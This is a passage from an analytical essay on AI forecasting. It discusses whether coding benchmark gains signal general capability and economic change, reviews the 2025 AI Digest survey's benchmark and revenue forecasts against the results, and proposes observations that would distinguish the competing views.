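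People who see coding as a sign of general ability should prefer an index that covers many subjects, such as the ECI, and look for progress on work that computers can't easily grade. A rise confined to coding and mathematics would only weakly support their view.

### Economic change

Forecasts of AI's economic effects combine predictions of what AI will be able to do and how widely people will use it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking people to predict the economy under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. Each scenario specifies, among other things, how much software work AI can do. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days, and in the rapid scenario, it surpasses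 all freelance software engineers.

On average, economists gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress. Yet every surveyed group's median forecast for US economic growth, including that of AI company employees, was 2.5% a year, not far above the usual forecasts of about 2%. Under the rapid scenario, economists expected growth of 3.5% and a fall in labour force participation from 62% to 55% by 2050. Those would be large changes, but the US has seen similar growth and participation rates before.

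Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about long-run economic outcomes mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how fast AI would improve. A better coding benchmark would therefore settle only the smaller part of this disagreement. The researchers also cite Erdil and Besiroglu, who put the chance of explosive economic growth by 2100 at about 50% if AI can broadly replace human labour. So Erdil can expect AGI to arrive late and still expect it to transform the economy.

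The main objection to inferring economic change from coding scores is that adoption depends on more than what AI can do. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Princeton researcher Arvind Narayanan argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. He acknowledges that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors, could someday make his framework a poor guide.

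On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski and Greg Burnham discussed why good benchmark scores had brought less change than expected. Adamczewski said that in 2020 he would have expected AI that could answer hard science questions like those in GPQA to affect the economy much more than models did when they scored about 50%. He admitted he had been naive about the benchmark, but he also suspected a systematic problem, that the complexity of long real-world tasks may be inherently hard to fit into a test.

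Burnham thought people had expected too much of GPQA. A model that does well on it can answer similar self-contained questions, but the test never measured how much that helps a working scientist. He said the same of GDPval, a set of tasks from many office occupations in which a model receives the necessary documents and usually produces another document. Doing well on it shows that people can hand such tasks to a model, much as programmers do with bug fixes, but an employee also has to handle the work surrounding those tasks.

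Burnham also disputed that the effects had been small, pointing to the enormous investment in AI and its growing revenue from consumers. He cited an older test that requires a system to work out what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and said that mastering it had removed a big obstacle to useful AI. Adamczewski replied that if AI had stopped improving at that point, it wouldn't have had much impact. Burnham disagreed, saying businesses would have taken years to make full use of even GPT-4's language skills. If he is right, the economic effect of a given score can keep growing long after the score stops changing.

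People who care about economic change should therefore watch adoption and field measures, especially software that people go on to use. Revenue is useful too, but it measures what customers pay for AI, not how much more they produce with it.

### Little beyond well-specified tasks

The most sceptical view is that AI systems improve at coding because computers can check code, and that the improvement won't reach work without such checks. *A Bear Case* predicts that reinforcement learning will make language models reliable tools for certain fixed tasks but won't generalise meaningfully beyond domains where answers are easy to verify. Naam, who is less sceptical, expects AI to become superhuman in highly verifiable fields such as formal mathematics and parts of programming, but says this doesn't automatically bring superhuman judgement elsewhere.

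The best argument against the strict version of this view is that coding agents are already useful on work that doesn't resemble the benchmarks. Burnham says they are, although he notes that companies may have trained them on far more kinds of task than outsiders can see. OpenAI's research tasks are also messier than a benchmark, and success on the longer ones has risen quickly. A sceptic could reply that these are still mostly computing tasks.

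80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the nature of the gap between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. To measure that gap, sceptics need tests that people grade. One is the Remote Labor Index, which takes real freelance jobs from Upwork and asks human judges whether the client would probably have accepted the AI's work. When Burnham described it, models were failing badly, and one that was asked to draw the Superman logo produced an unrecognisable blob.

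### What the 2025 survey got right and wrong

The AI Digest survey provides a small test of these views because it asked the same people about benchmark scores and revenue. Epoch AI's review gives these results:

| Question | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
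| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Some respondents had reasoned that companies were training their models to do well on it, and that scores usually rise quickly to the ceiling once they start to climb. Epoch AI's reviewer agreed with these arguments and was puzzled that the result wasn't closer to 90%. He doubted that faulty tasks were responsible, because the estimated error rate was only 5% to 10% and 87% of the tasks had been solved by at least one of the many models Epoch AI had run.

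Later audits make faulty tasks a much better explanation. Aggarwal and Hu's check flagged 23% of the benchmark's tasks as having overly strict tests, and leading systems solved only 31% of those tasks on average. The best system at the end of 2025 scored 80.9% overall. It would have solved about 96% of the other tasks if it solved 31% of the flagged ones, and about 90% if it solved half of the flagged ones. A forecast of 88% may therefore have been about right, or even too low, for sound tasks.

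The starting score was also misleading, because OpenAI's 71.7% didn't count under the survey's rule on repeated attempts. Anyone who extended the trend from that score started almost ten points too high. The miss on SWE-bench is therefore weak evidence that AI progress was slow, especially given the fast progress on Cybench and OSWorld.

The revenue forecast was too low by almost half. Correcting the outdated starting figure to $6.4 billion doesn't remove the error, because many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, and even tripling gives only $19.2 billion. A more accurate forecast was possible. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted $18 billion for OpenAI alone, and the AI Futures Project puts OpenAI's actual figure at about $20 billion.

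Most respondents therefore predicted the systems' scores fairly well but underestimated how much customers would pay for the systems. That counts against the idea that good scores bring little commercial value. But it is one year's result for three companies, and it doesn't show that AI had a large effect on the wider economy. The $30.4 billion is less than 0.03% of annual world output. Revenue can be double what forecasters expected while economic growth barely changes, so this result is consistent with Adamczewski's disappointment.

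### Observations that would divide the camps

*How much does better AI speed up AI research?* A faster rise in scores isn't enough to tell, because extra spending can also cause one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds that feedback can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible, and that progress can be rapid without self-amplifying feedback. A better test would be for an AI company to assign research teams one of two models at random and give each team the same computing budget. If the models were five ECI points apart, the teams with the better model would have to do roughly twice as much research to pass Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 15% a point. If they did only a quarter more, or about 5% a point, that would suggest the feedback is still far too weak to be self-amplifying.

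*Does coding ability carry over to other work?* Burnham suggests keeping two very different tests hidden, such as office temp work and video games, and seeing whether scores on both rise together. The same comparison would work with coding and the Remote Labor Index. If a large jump in coding came with a clear rise in how much of the models' freelance work human judges accept, it would support the view that models are becoming more capable in general. If the freelance score hardly moved over several such jumps, the progress would look narrow. The tasks would have to stay private, because a developer could make the result harder to interpret by training on similar freelance jobs.

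We can test whether capable systems change the economy quickly only once such systems exist, for example when AI can do almost all five-day freelance software jobs as cheaply and reliably as people. It would be evidence for rapid economic change if companies that adopted these systems early then released much more software that customers used than similar companies that adopted later. Early adopters writing far more code while their customers used no more software would be evidence against it.

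Sceptics think AI improves only where the work is well specified, and not on messy work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 35% of research tasks of four to eight hours. A rise to 80% by the end of 2027, on a similar mix of tasks, would be hard to reconcile with the sceptics' view. They would have a strong case if success on OpenAI's tasks stayed near 35% while benchmark time horizons doubled several more times.
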